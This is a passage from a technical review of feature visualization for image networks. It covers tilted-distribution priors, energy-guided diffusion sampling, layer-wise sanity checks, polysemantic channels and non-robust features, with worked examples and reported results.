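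*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires the prompt to consist of real words. It gives the language model BERT a sentence with gaps and adjustable vectors that influence how BERT fills them. Stable Diffusion makes an image from the completed sentence, and the gradient of the classifier's output runs back through the image and the chosen words to the vectors. This gradient was too weak to guide the search, so the method also rewards BERT for choosing, in each gap, the word that has so far given the best average activation. Another model then captions the successful images, and a language model uses the captions to write a report on the classifier's biases.

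Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with photographs in which a heatmap marked the regions that mattered to a feature. Participants more often said that DEXTER's images resembled the photographs in meaning or context, and that DiffExplainer's resembled them in shape, texture or colour. Real words thus seem to preserve the subject better than the visual detail. The written report narrows the explanation further because it can include only what the captions describe. For example, a texture without a name could activate the classifier and appear in the image but be missing from the report.

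### The distribution closest to the prior

With a code or a prompt search, it is hard to say how much naturalness the search has given up for a stronger activation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhou and colleagues, makes the exchange explicit. Among the distributions q whose average activation, written E_q[s], is at least m, they seek the one closest to the distribution p of natural images. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

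KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q/p)],

which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The solution, with β in place of the earlier λ, is

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z(β).

Here Z(β) is the average of exp(βs) over natural images, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This q_β is called a tilted distribution. Suppose that m is higher than the average activation of natural images, and that β is set so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m. For any other q, the definition of q_β gives

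log(q/p) = log(q/q_β) + βs − log Z(β).

Averaging both sides over q turns this into

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[s] − log Z(β).

Since KL(q‖q_β) cannot be negative and E_q[s] is at least m, KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z(β). Only the tilted distribution q_β reaches this minimum, because KL(q‖q_β) is zero only when q equals q_β.

The number β sets how much rarer an image can be, for each extra unit of activation, and still appear equally often. That factor is e^β, or about 2.7 when β = 1. Raising β raises the average activation at a rate equal to the variance of s under q_β, so each reachable m has only one β, which a computer can find by trial. If natural images already average m or more, β is zero.

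The same formula shows why a hand-made regularizer is also a prior. The image with the highest s(x) − λR(x) is also the image with the highest value of

exp(−λR(x)) · exp(s(x)),

which is a tilted distribution with β = 1 and a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Anyone who chooses a penalty thereby assumes how common each image is, even without thinking of it that way. In the eight-pixel example, the alternating strip has a total variation of 7 and the single edge has 1. At λ = 1, the penalty amounts to assuming that the edge is e⁶, or about 400, times as common as the strip. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that shrinking all pixel values at each step assumes a bell-shaped distribution centred on the average image, and that a search with no penalty treats all images as equally likely, static included.

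Finding the peak of a distribution is still different from drawing samples from it. Suppose every pixel is random, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on mid-grey. The most probable image is uniform grey, but practically every sample is speckled. Zhou and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, the probability that a sample falls within half the typical distance from the peak is at most exp(−9d/64), which is about one in a million for just 100 pixels. An optimized image is a peak of this kind, so it may look unlike nearly all the images its own prior would produce.

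### A rare pattern under two priors

Suppose there are only three kinds of image. Plain images do not activate the unit, fur activates it moderately, and a rare, faint pattern activates it strongly. With β = 1, multiplying each prior probability by exp(s) gives the following shares.

| Kind of image | Prior p | Activation s | p · exp(s) | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.899 | 0 | 0.899 | 44% |
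| Fur | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 36% |
| Faint pattern | 0.001 | 6 | 0.403 | 20% |

The pattern appears in one in a thousand ordinary images but in about one in five samples. Suppose a generator has learned the prior badly and assigns the pattern a probability of one in a million, with the lost probability going to plain images. The pattern's weight falls to 0.0004 and its share to about 0.025%, or one sample in 4,000. The unit hasn't changed, but anyone who looked at the samples would conclude that it detects fur.

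Measuring the activation would give only partial warning. With the wrong prior, the average activation falls from 1.91 to 0.90, but a researcher can restore it to 1.91 by raising β to about 2.1. The samples are then 85% fur and less than 4% faint pattern, so a person who sees four images will miss the pattern 86% of the time, compared with 41% with the correct prior.

If the pattern occurs in only one ordinary image in a million, the share of 0.025% is correct. Fur is 100,000 times as common, so an explanation of what usually activates the unit can leave the pattern out without being wrong. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, "fur" is then a fairly faithful explanation for the range of ordinary photographs.

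Leaving out the pattern is still an error if the question is what the unit can respond to. The pattern activates the unit three times as strongly as fur does, and although it is rare in photographs, someone could add it deliberately or a new camera could produce it in every picture. A researcher interested in such cases can demand a higher activation by raising β. At β = 3, the pattern makes up 61% of the samples. Raising β works only if the generator gives the pattern some probability and the sampling procedure can find it.

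The example also treats the pattern as a separate kind of image. In practice, a faint pattern may lie on top of fur in photographs that look ordinary to people. The pattern could then be common without anyone noticing it, and a prior that left it out would be wrong about both photographs and the unit.

### Energy-guided sampling

To draw samples from a tilted distribution, Zhou and colleagues steer a diffusion model directly by the activation, without a prompt. At every denoising step, their method

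1. estimates the clean image that the current noisy image will become;
2. computes the activation s for that estimate, and the gradient of s with respect to the noisy image;
3. takes the normal denoising step, then shifts the image along the gradient by an amount proportional to β.

They call this energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling, or EnergyDPS, where "energy" means the activation score. They prove that a perfectly corrected version would sample exactly from q_β. The correction requires knowing the tilted distribution at every noise level, which nobody can compute in general, so the practical method uses the activation of the estimated clean image instead. Its samples therefore only approximate q_β.

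*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) had already used activations from regions of the human brain to guide a diffusion model. Checking that the images maximize a region's response would require new brain scans, which the paper left to future work. With an artificial network, researchers can check by feeding in the image and measuring the activation.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, an image network that Meta trained without labels. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on a million ImageNet photographs and used its features. Each feature has an activation at every position in the image, and they combined these activations into a single score, giving 30% of the weight to the highest and 70% to the average, partly because this suppressed repetitive textures. The score therefore discourages one kind of unnatural image even without the prior.

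One feature illustrates what β does. At low activations, the samples mostly showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the court became less consistent. The most strongly activating images alone would suggest that the feature detects balls, but a court with no ball also activates it.

### Ratings at matched activation

To compare EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer fairly, Zhou and colleagues tuned each method until its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four dataset images that activate it most. They did this for 100 randomly chosen features. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, then rated the results. For each feature and method, a rater saw four images without the method's name, described what they had in common and scored from 1 to 4 how clear the shared concept was.

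| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Clarity, four people | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Clarity, Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Spread of descriptions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The human scores in the table are averages of the four individual results. The paper's summary gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages of only the first three people. EnergyDPS ranks first either way, and all six raters put it first, but they differed widely on the size of its advantage. One person gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. The last row measures how much the raters' descriptions of a feature differed in meaning. EnergyDPS was only slightly ahead of DiffExplainer on that measure.

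Without matched activations, a method could produce clear images simply by activating the feature less. At equal activation, EnergyDPS gives more readable images than competing methods, which is solid evidence of plausibility. Nobody checked whether the descriptions were correct, or whether the images helped people predict the feature's response to new photographs.

The methods also differ in more than the generator. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows how misleading such differences can be in the related task of scoring how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output. A standard method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a black image to the photograph. Newer methods replace the black image with noise and the line with a path made by a generative model, and their developers had credited the path for the better results.

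Kavak and Wachinger changed one part at a time. A straight path between the same two images scored as well or better. Starting from random noise, without a generative model, matched or beat the elaborate versions for all six combinations of dataset and classifier. This finding does not apply directly to visualization, which needs some source of images. But EnergyDPS differs from its rivals in training data and sampling procedure as well as in lacking a prompt, so the ratings cannot show which difference made its images clearer.

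### What prompts cannot express

Zhou and colleagues argue that the prompt is what holds DiffExplainer and DEXTER back. A prompt-based method can choose only among the distributions that some prompt produces. If q is one of these and reaches the required activation m, the equation used to derive q_β implies

KL(q‖p) − KL(q_β‖p) ≥ KL(q‖q_β).

The right side is the distance between the prompt's distribution and the ideal one. The left side is the extra departure from natural images that results from using the prompt. If no prompt comes close to the ideal distribution for a feature, every prompt that activates the feature enough must be less natural than necessary. Zhou and colleagues expect this for features that are too fine-grained to put into words or that combine several unrelated things. Class outputs such as "bee" are easier because they already have names.

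The inequality is correct, but it holds for any restricted set of distributions, including the images a particular generator can make. It does not establish that prompts actually miss many features. Zhou and colleagues rely on examples to show that. On feature 9863, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes, the best image from DEXTER's real-word prompts had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues also report that the search was unstable, so it may have missed a suitable prompt.

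DiffExplainer's soft prompts reached 16.5 on the same feature, so soft prompts can produce images that activate such features strongly. For many features, however, DiffExplainer's images showed different subjects from the dataset images. EnergyDPS stayed closer to the dataset images, but some of the resemblance may come from shared photographs, because its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, the source of the dataset images. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on other data. Zhou and colleagues consider the comparison conservative because Stable Diffusion is the stronger image model, but that strength does not remove the advantage EnergyDPS has from training on ImageNet.

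### How much the prior contributes

Zhou and colleagues tested the prior's effect directly by repeating the experiment with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The average score on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the samples and that people should interpret the images relative to the prior used to generate them.

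More worryingly, even the face model beat MACO, which scored 0.42, although the 100 features were chosen at random and not for being face features. On the other quality measure, NRQM, the face model scored 6.74 and the ImageNet model 6.78. Scores like these barely depend on whether the generator suits the features, so a good score is no evidence that an image shows what a feature tracks.

Another experiment kept the activation roughly constant and added a second goal. Besides the feature's activation, the sampler now also had to raise a text-alignment score f, which measures how well CLIP thinks an image matches a description of a great white shark under water. The distribution becomes

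q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)),

where η sets the weight of the text. Across four samples, the alignment score rose from 4 to 41 while the activation stayed between 16 and 18, and the subject of the images changed markedly. The same happened when the second goal was to resemble a given reference picture: the samples came to look like the picture, at nearly the same activation.

Zhou and colleagues take this as a warning against adding outside goals when the aim is to explain a feature. The warning also applies to priors. Since exp(ηf(x)) multiplies p(x), adding the text score is the same as switching to a prior that favours sharks. The experiment therefore shows that two priors can give quite different pictures of one feature at the same activation, and we can't tell from the activation which picture, if either, is right.

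A natural-image prior is easier to defend than a shark prior, because the network learned from natural images and will mostly receive them. But the strongly activating samples are not typical natural images. For one feature, unguided samples had an average activation of 0.001. As Zhou and colleagues raised this to 6, 10 and then 16, a standard measure of distance from the unguided samples rose from 0.3 to 30, 49 and 65. The prior therefore has to rank images that are far from anything common, where its training data are least informative.

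They also acknowledge that such a prior may favour naturalistic images while missing "non-natural but model-relevant evidence", which is the main point of the worked example. If the generator assigns too little probability to a faint pattern, the pattern will seldom appear in the samples, and the samples will look no worse without it.

### Do generators and people agree on what is natural?

If generators score images much as people do, the readable images they produce are unsurprising. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested whether they do, using 25 openly available image and video generators. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to an image, and its prediction error, or loss, tends to be lower for images that fit what it has learned. Fukiage used this loss as a stand-in for how improbable an image is under the model.

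The loss of a single image was a poor measure of how natural it looks, because it depends mainly on the scene's content and complexity. For example, removing shadows can lower the loss even though people find the result less natural. Fukiage therefore compared pairs of images with nearly the same content. In one set, the altered version of each face had its eyes and mouth turned upside down. People find this grotesque in an upright face but hardly notice it when the whole face is upside down (the Thatcher effect). In the other set, the altered versions of computer-made scenes had wrong shadows, reflections or light directions.

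Observers rated every image for naturalness from 1 to 5. For each pair, Fukiage compared the drop in the human rating with the rise in the model's loss:

h = rating(original) − rating(altered)

u = loss(altered) − loss(original)

For the best generators, the correlation between h and u was 0.84 for the 280 pairs of faces and 0.64 for the 288 pairs of scenes. The models also showed the Thatcher effect. They disagreed with people about the colour of reflections. People noticed small mismatches in colour, but these mismatches raised the models' losses less.

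These results support using generators to make explanations readable, since the generators have learned some of what people find natural without any training on human ratings. But this agreement makes explanations harder to check. If the generator and the viewer find the same things unnatural, the viewer is unlikely to notice what the generator left out. Agreement with people is also not evidence that a generator agrees with the network under study, which may respond to patterns that both people and the generator disregard.

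Energy-guided sampling also requires the prior to compare images with different content, which the raw losses did badly. This comparison determines how often fur and a faint pattern should appear, whereas Fukiage's good results come from comparing two versions of one scene. Fukiage cites earlier findings that generative models often assign a higher likelihood to images from outside their training data than to the training images themselves. A generator that gives a pattern a probability of one in a million may therefore be wrong by a large factor in either direction, even if its ratings of faces and shadows are close to human ratings.

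## What a strongly activating image can and cannot show

Priors affect which strongly activating image a search returns. Whatever the image, though, the search establishes only that it activates the unit strongly. People who say that a unit "responds to fur" usually mean more than that, and the phrase has three meanings that researchers often run together:

- an image of fur gives the unit its highest possible activation;
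- fur is what appears in the natural inputs on which the unit is active;
- adding or removing fur, with everything else unchanged, changes the activation.

### A unit with three different answers

Suppose a unit's activation is

s = 2g + 6p,

where g is the share of the image covered by grass and p is the share covered by a certain pattern of fine stripes. In the photographs that the network receives, the stripes never occur, and grass occurs only in pictures of cows.

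| Image | Grass, g | Stripes, p | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cow on grass | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| The same photograph with sand in place of the cow | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| The same photograph with sand in place of the grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass everywhere | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stripes everywhere | 0 | 1 | 6 |

A researcher who maximized this feature's activation would call it a stripe detector, one who looked through photographs would call it a cow detector, and one who edited the photographs would call it a grass detector.

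Olah and colleagues argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimization separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. In this example, optimization removes the cow, but it produces stripes instead of grass because it finds the strongest cause, which need not be what activates the feature in photographs.

An optimized image can produce a much higher activation than ordinary inputs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) searched for such images using a model that predicts brain activity. The optimized image activated the model's version of a face-responsive brain area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper cautions that the model need not treat this image as a face in any everyday sense. It compared the image with only one photograph and one line drawing, so another face might have come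 closer to the optimized image's activation.

A unit can also respond to several different kinds of natural input. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of photographs accounted for 31%. Channel 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at its strongest inputs would miss the animals.

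The 1.5% may understate how much the top photographs matter, because Oikarinen and Weng added up absolute changes, including thousands of tiny ones. Each top photograph had nearly eight times the average effect. But a description based on the top photographs alone leaves out much of what a channel does.

### Comparing visualizations with photographs, layer by layer

If a visualization of the class "cat" shows how a network recognizes cats in photographs, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used this idea as a sanity check on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They visualized units in the last layer, because each stands for a known class, and used the method from *Feature Visualization*.

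At each layer they compared the activations produced by two images, using Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the activations in each list and measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They calculated it for three kinds of pair:

- r_same: two photographs of the same class;
- r_diff: two photographs of different classes;
- r_vis: a photograph and a visualization of the same class.

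They then put the results for visualizations on a common scale:

normalized similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

The similarity is 1 when the visualization resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if r_same were 0.5, r_diff 0.3 and r_vis 0.35, the similarity would be 0.25.

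Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Geirhos and colleagues therefore chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each and compared only a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified and the few layers where r_same and r_diff were less than 0.01 apart, and they smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers.

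The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the first two thirds, a cat visualization produced activations about as close to those for cat photographs as pictures of aeroplanes or pizza did. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

Differences in the earliest layers may not matter, since a picture can have odd edges and colours and still show a cat. But the similarity stays low in layers whose units, according to *Feature Visualization*, respond to parts of objects. The late rise in similarity is only weak evidence that the network recognizes the two kinds of image in the same way. Both strongly activate the "cat" output, so their activations are likely to become more alike near the end, however the earlier layers processed them.

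Even close to the output, the activations a visualization produces can poorly resemble those of photographs. When Görgün and colleagues mapped last-hidden-layer activations for photographs of five dog breeds, the breeds formed five separate clusters. The Fourier visualizations of all five breeds fell on a single point, away from every photograph. A ResNet50 assigned only 21% of its Fourier visualizations, and 29% of its MACO visualizations, to the class whose output the search had maximized. The rest raised another class's output even higher.

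A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed the check only because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for networks, and from NINCO, which has none of ImageNet's classes. On these new scales, the visualizations still scored low everywhere except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a simple shift in the data cannot explain the result, unless the shift is much larger than the one between ImageNet and NINCO.

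This control only shows that a network responds consistently to two unfamiliar photographs of the same class, but a visualization is a different kind of picture. Comparing photographs with paintings or sketches of the same class would show how much a change in the kind of picture alone reduces the similarity between the network's responses.

The check covered one visualization method, one network and ten output units, so other methods and units inside the network might do better or worse. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, because a misleading visualization could also pass. They imagine a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow has nothing to do with the activation.

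An image may not always need a high correlation to explain a unit well. The correlation includes all the units in a layer, even those that contribute nothing to the unit under study. A picture of plain grass would explain the grass unit better than a picture of a cow, but it might score worse because it would not activate the units that respond to horns and hooves. A low score is therefore strong evidence against an image that researchers present as a typical cat, but weaker evidence against one that isolates a single cause.

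### What a maximum reveals about other inputs

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well a viewer could predict the activation for a new input from a perfect visualization, which shows exactly which inputs give the lowest and highest activations and what those activations are. A viewer who always guesses the midpoint of those two values is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. They proved that, for many kinds of function, no way of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error.

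An example with a single input x between 0 and 1 shows why. Take two units:

f(x) = 0 up to x = ½, then 2x − 1

g(x) = 2x up to x = ½, then 1

Both have a lowest value of 0 at x = 0 and a highest value of 1 at x = 1, so both can have the same visualization. At x = ½, however, f is 0 and g is 1. Any prediction for that point is wrong by at least ½ for one of them. The activation of f exceeds ½ only in the last quarter of the range, whereas that of g exceeds it in the last three quarters. The viewer cannot tell a unit that is mostly off from one that is mostly on. (The flat stretches create ties for the lowest and highest points, but a slight tilt would remove the ties and hardly change the gap.)

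Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little. In the table, "no" means the visualization guarantees neither an exact prediction nor an arbitrarily close one.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the viewer predict its value? | Can the viewer tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
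| It is a neural network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It never changes direction between rising and falling | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never curves downwards | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
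| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Most strikingly, a strongly activating image cannot show which weighted sum produced the activation. For example, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 at (0, 1) and both 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

A regularizer can help in this case, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Suppose the search maximizes w·x − λ‖x − c‖², where w is the list of weights and c is a uniform grey image. The best image is c + w/(2λ), provided λ is large enough to keep every pixel within its allowed range. Its difference from grey is then proportional to the weights, so adding the constraint reveals all the weights of a function this simple.

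A worst-case theorem proves that misleading functions exist, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens. People who see visualizations predict some units' responses better than chance, so many trained units are evidently not worst cases.

The objection is right that the theorem gives no reason to expect most visualizations to mislead, and similar arguments apply to a handful of strongly activating photographs. But the theorem does show that an image alone cannot justify an interpretation of it. Any confidence in the interpretation has to come from knowledge about the network or from tests on other inputs. This is especially important because someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations misleading.

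Geirhos and colleagues found only weak evidence that simpler units are easier to explain. Among 84 units of InceptionV1, people tended to find a unit easier to interpret when its gradient changed direction less at the start of the search, with a correlation of −0.36. But a second measure of simplicity, how far the search strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to interpretability.

### Units with several unrelated triggers

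A single image is especially likely to mislead when a unit has several triggers. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. If a clock adds 5 to such a channel's activation and a cauliflower adds another 5, an image with both scores 10. The search will therefore tend to blend the two, although hardly any photograph contains both. The MACO image of channel 1660 shows parts of clocks among cauliflower patterns. For other units, the search may produce an image with only one of the triggers.

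Starting the search several times doesn't necessarily help, because different random starting images usually lead to much the same result. *Feature Visualization* instead optimizes several images together and penalizes similarity between them:

maximize Σ s(xₐ) − λ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where the second sum runs over pairs of different images. G is a table that records, for every two channels in a layer, how strongly they are active at the same positions. Because G adds up over all positions, moving an object to another part of the image hardly changes it. This diversity term revealed several types of ball for one unit and, for unit 55, the mixture of cats, foxes and cars.

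The term also makes the images differ even when a unit has only one trigger, and it can add unrelated details, such as eyes. Variety among the images is therefore weak evidence that the unit has several triggers. What the images have in common can be more informative. For unit 143, fur appeared in every image, including those without eyes.

Variety can also come from photographs. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters according to the network's activations. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started a search from this blurry average. For the "grocery store" output, the searches produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The network's most confident labels for two of the fruit images were "custard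 apple" and "fig", ahead of "grocery store".

Separate starting points stop the search from merging red and green peppers into one confused picture. But the researcher chooses the number of clusters, so the number of images is not evidence of how many kinds of input activate the unit. Some of the content in each image also comes from the photographs used to make its starting point.

A more direct approach is to split the unit. Hesse and colleagues compared the earlier channels that activate channel 1660 on clock photographs with those that activate it on cauliflower photographs. They made two copies of the channel, one for each object, and removed from each copy the connections that mattered clearly more for the other object. A third channel subtracts the input that both copies include, so the total still equals the original activation. Across all the channels they split, the copies reached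 114% and 125% of the original activation on photographs of their own class, and −9% and −21% on photographs of the other. The MACO images also became cleaner, although a trace of cauliflower remained in the clock image.

That method needs class labels. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do without them. Before any further processing, a unit's activation is a sum of contributions from the previous layer,

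a = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + b,

where each q is an earlier activation and each w is a weight. DUNE takes the inputs that activate the unit most and groups those with similar patterns of contributions. Each group gets its own subunit. A weight goes to the group or groups where its contribution clearly dominates, or to all of them in equal shares if none does. If a = q₁ + q₂ + q₃, for instance, and q₁ matters mainly for dogs, q₂ mainly for violins and q₃ equally for both, the subunits are q₁ + ½q₃ and q₂ + ½q₃. They always add up to the original unit, and researchers can visualize each one separately.

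A split can reproduce the unit exactly without separating its triggers, as it would if two subunits each got half of every weight. Bağcı and colleagues therefore also measured how coherent the subunits were, and found them at least as coherent as those from the best competing methods. DUNE forms its groups only from the strongest inputs, so it could still miss a trigger that produces weaker activations, such as dogs for channel 136, unless the researcher includes enough weaker inputs.

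### Feature accentuation

Sometimes the question is why a unit responded to one particular photograph, such as one that the network misclassified. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from that photograph, x₀, and exaggerates whatever raises the activation:

x* = argmax E[s(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖].

Here h gives the activations at an earlier layer, and τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The penalty keeps the network's internal response close to its response to the original photograph. It worked best at an early layer. Penalizing differences in pixels instead produced only faint patterns across the whole picture, and penalizing differences at a deep layer produced distortions.

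The paper reports a version of the sanity check that averages correlations over all layers. With a moderate λ, accentuated images resembled photographs of the target class more than those photographs resembled one another. Some of this similarity comes from the method itself, since the search starts from a photograph and the penalty preserves part of the response to it. Exaggerated features may also bring an image closer to its class average than most real photographs are.

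In one case, a network had classified a barber's shop as a truck, and accentuation suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side. But the method can suggest things that were never there. Accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produced bus-like details, although the iguana had strongly suppressed that output. The changed image shows what would raise the activation, which may differ from what produced it in the original. To reduce this risk, the paper shows the changes only in regions that a separate method marks as important in the original photograph.

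In a small test, people chose which of two photographs activated a unit more. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with strongly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation, but the result is uncertain because the standard errors it lists are about five points each, twice the gap between accentuated images and photographs.

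The paper also notes that its penalty may make spurious features harder to find, because exposing one can require an image that departs from the original. In the cow photograph, a penalty that allowed more grass but not stripes would lead the search to grass, which is what raises the activation in ordinary photographs. It would also hide the fact that the same area of stripes raises the activation three times as much as grass does.

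## Inputs that look meaningless to people but inform networks

The faint stripes in the cow example are invented, but real image collections contain patterns invisible to people that predict what a photograph shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary networks learn such patterns because training rewards anything that helps predict the label, not only features people recognize, such as a tail or ears. If they are right, some of the static that regularizers remove from visualizations is part of what the network has learned. They conclude that explanation methods with built-in priors "actually hide features" that matter to the network.

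### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful even when an attacker makes the worst possible change δ to each image, within a set limit:

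E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. For example, suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two measurements, one of shape and one of a faint texture, and an attacker can change either by up to 0.2.

| | Shape | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cats | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average for dogs | −1 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.05 |
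| Images classified correctly from this alone | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness, E[y · f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change of 0.2 | 0.57 | −0.89 |

The texture distinguishes cats from dogs better than the shape does, but a change of 0.2 gives a typical cat the texture of a typical dog. Someone who cannot see differences that small would find the texture meaningless. If the two measurements vary independently, the most accurate weighted sum gives the texture 40 times the weight of the shape.

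### The relabelling experiment

To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features point to the right answer. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs with their correct labels.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training photograph by a fixed rule, for example "deer" for every cat.
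3. Change the photograph very slightly, until the network classifies it as a deer.
4. Label the changed photograph "deer", although people still see a cat.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these changed and relabelled photographs only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They also ran a version that picked the target class at random for each photograph, and repeated both versions on a restricted form of ImageNet.

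| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned what people see in the training set would do worse than guessing, because it would label every cat in the test set a deer. Nothing visible in the training pictures labeled "deer" resembled a deer, so the new network must have learned to recognize deer from the perturbations, which must therefore share something with real photographs of deer. If the perturbations had only exploited a quirk of the original network, the new network would have learned that quirk and failed on real photographs.

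In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated photographs until each one's activations, just before a robust network's output, matched those of a chosen training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had good accuracy and considerable resistance to adversarial examples. When they built the dataset with an ordinary network instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The training data therefore contribute to networks' vulnerability.

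The account may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data probably learn similar non-robust features. Among five network designs, the ones that learned most from the relabelled set were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Leaks, distillation and constructed bugs

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies the same year. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the researchers who were sceptical at first replicated and extended the findings. But the replies also narrowed what the experiment proves.

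The perturbations may contain faint traces of things people could see. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so a change towards "plane" may make a picture of a dog very slightly bluer. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% on the random-class set, so ordinary cues explain a good part of the 63.3% result on that set, and perhaps more than this simple classifier could detect. It reached only 6.8% on the fixed-rule set, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result on the fixed-rule set is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower than the 63.3%.

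In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to an accuracy of 63.1%, used it to relabel the training set, and kept only the 18,768 photographs it got wrong, with the wrong labels. A new network trained on these errors alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In a variant, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned a digit to each picture in a set of clothing images, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A network trained on the clothes with these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace regards the relabelling experiment as another case of distillation, in which one network's outputs pass on what it has learned to a second network.

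This is compatible with the original argument, because whatever passes between the networks still has to work on new photographs. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that has linked green backgrounds to frogs. When it mistakes horses in green fields for frogs, those mistakes can teach another network the same link, which does help to identify frogs. In Wallace's experiments, information could also pass through a network's mistakes because they show which images it treats as similar. The fixed rule prevents this, since labelling every cat as a deer reveals nothing about the network, so the information can only come from the perturbations.

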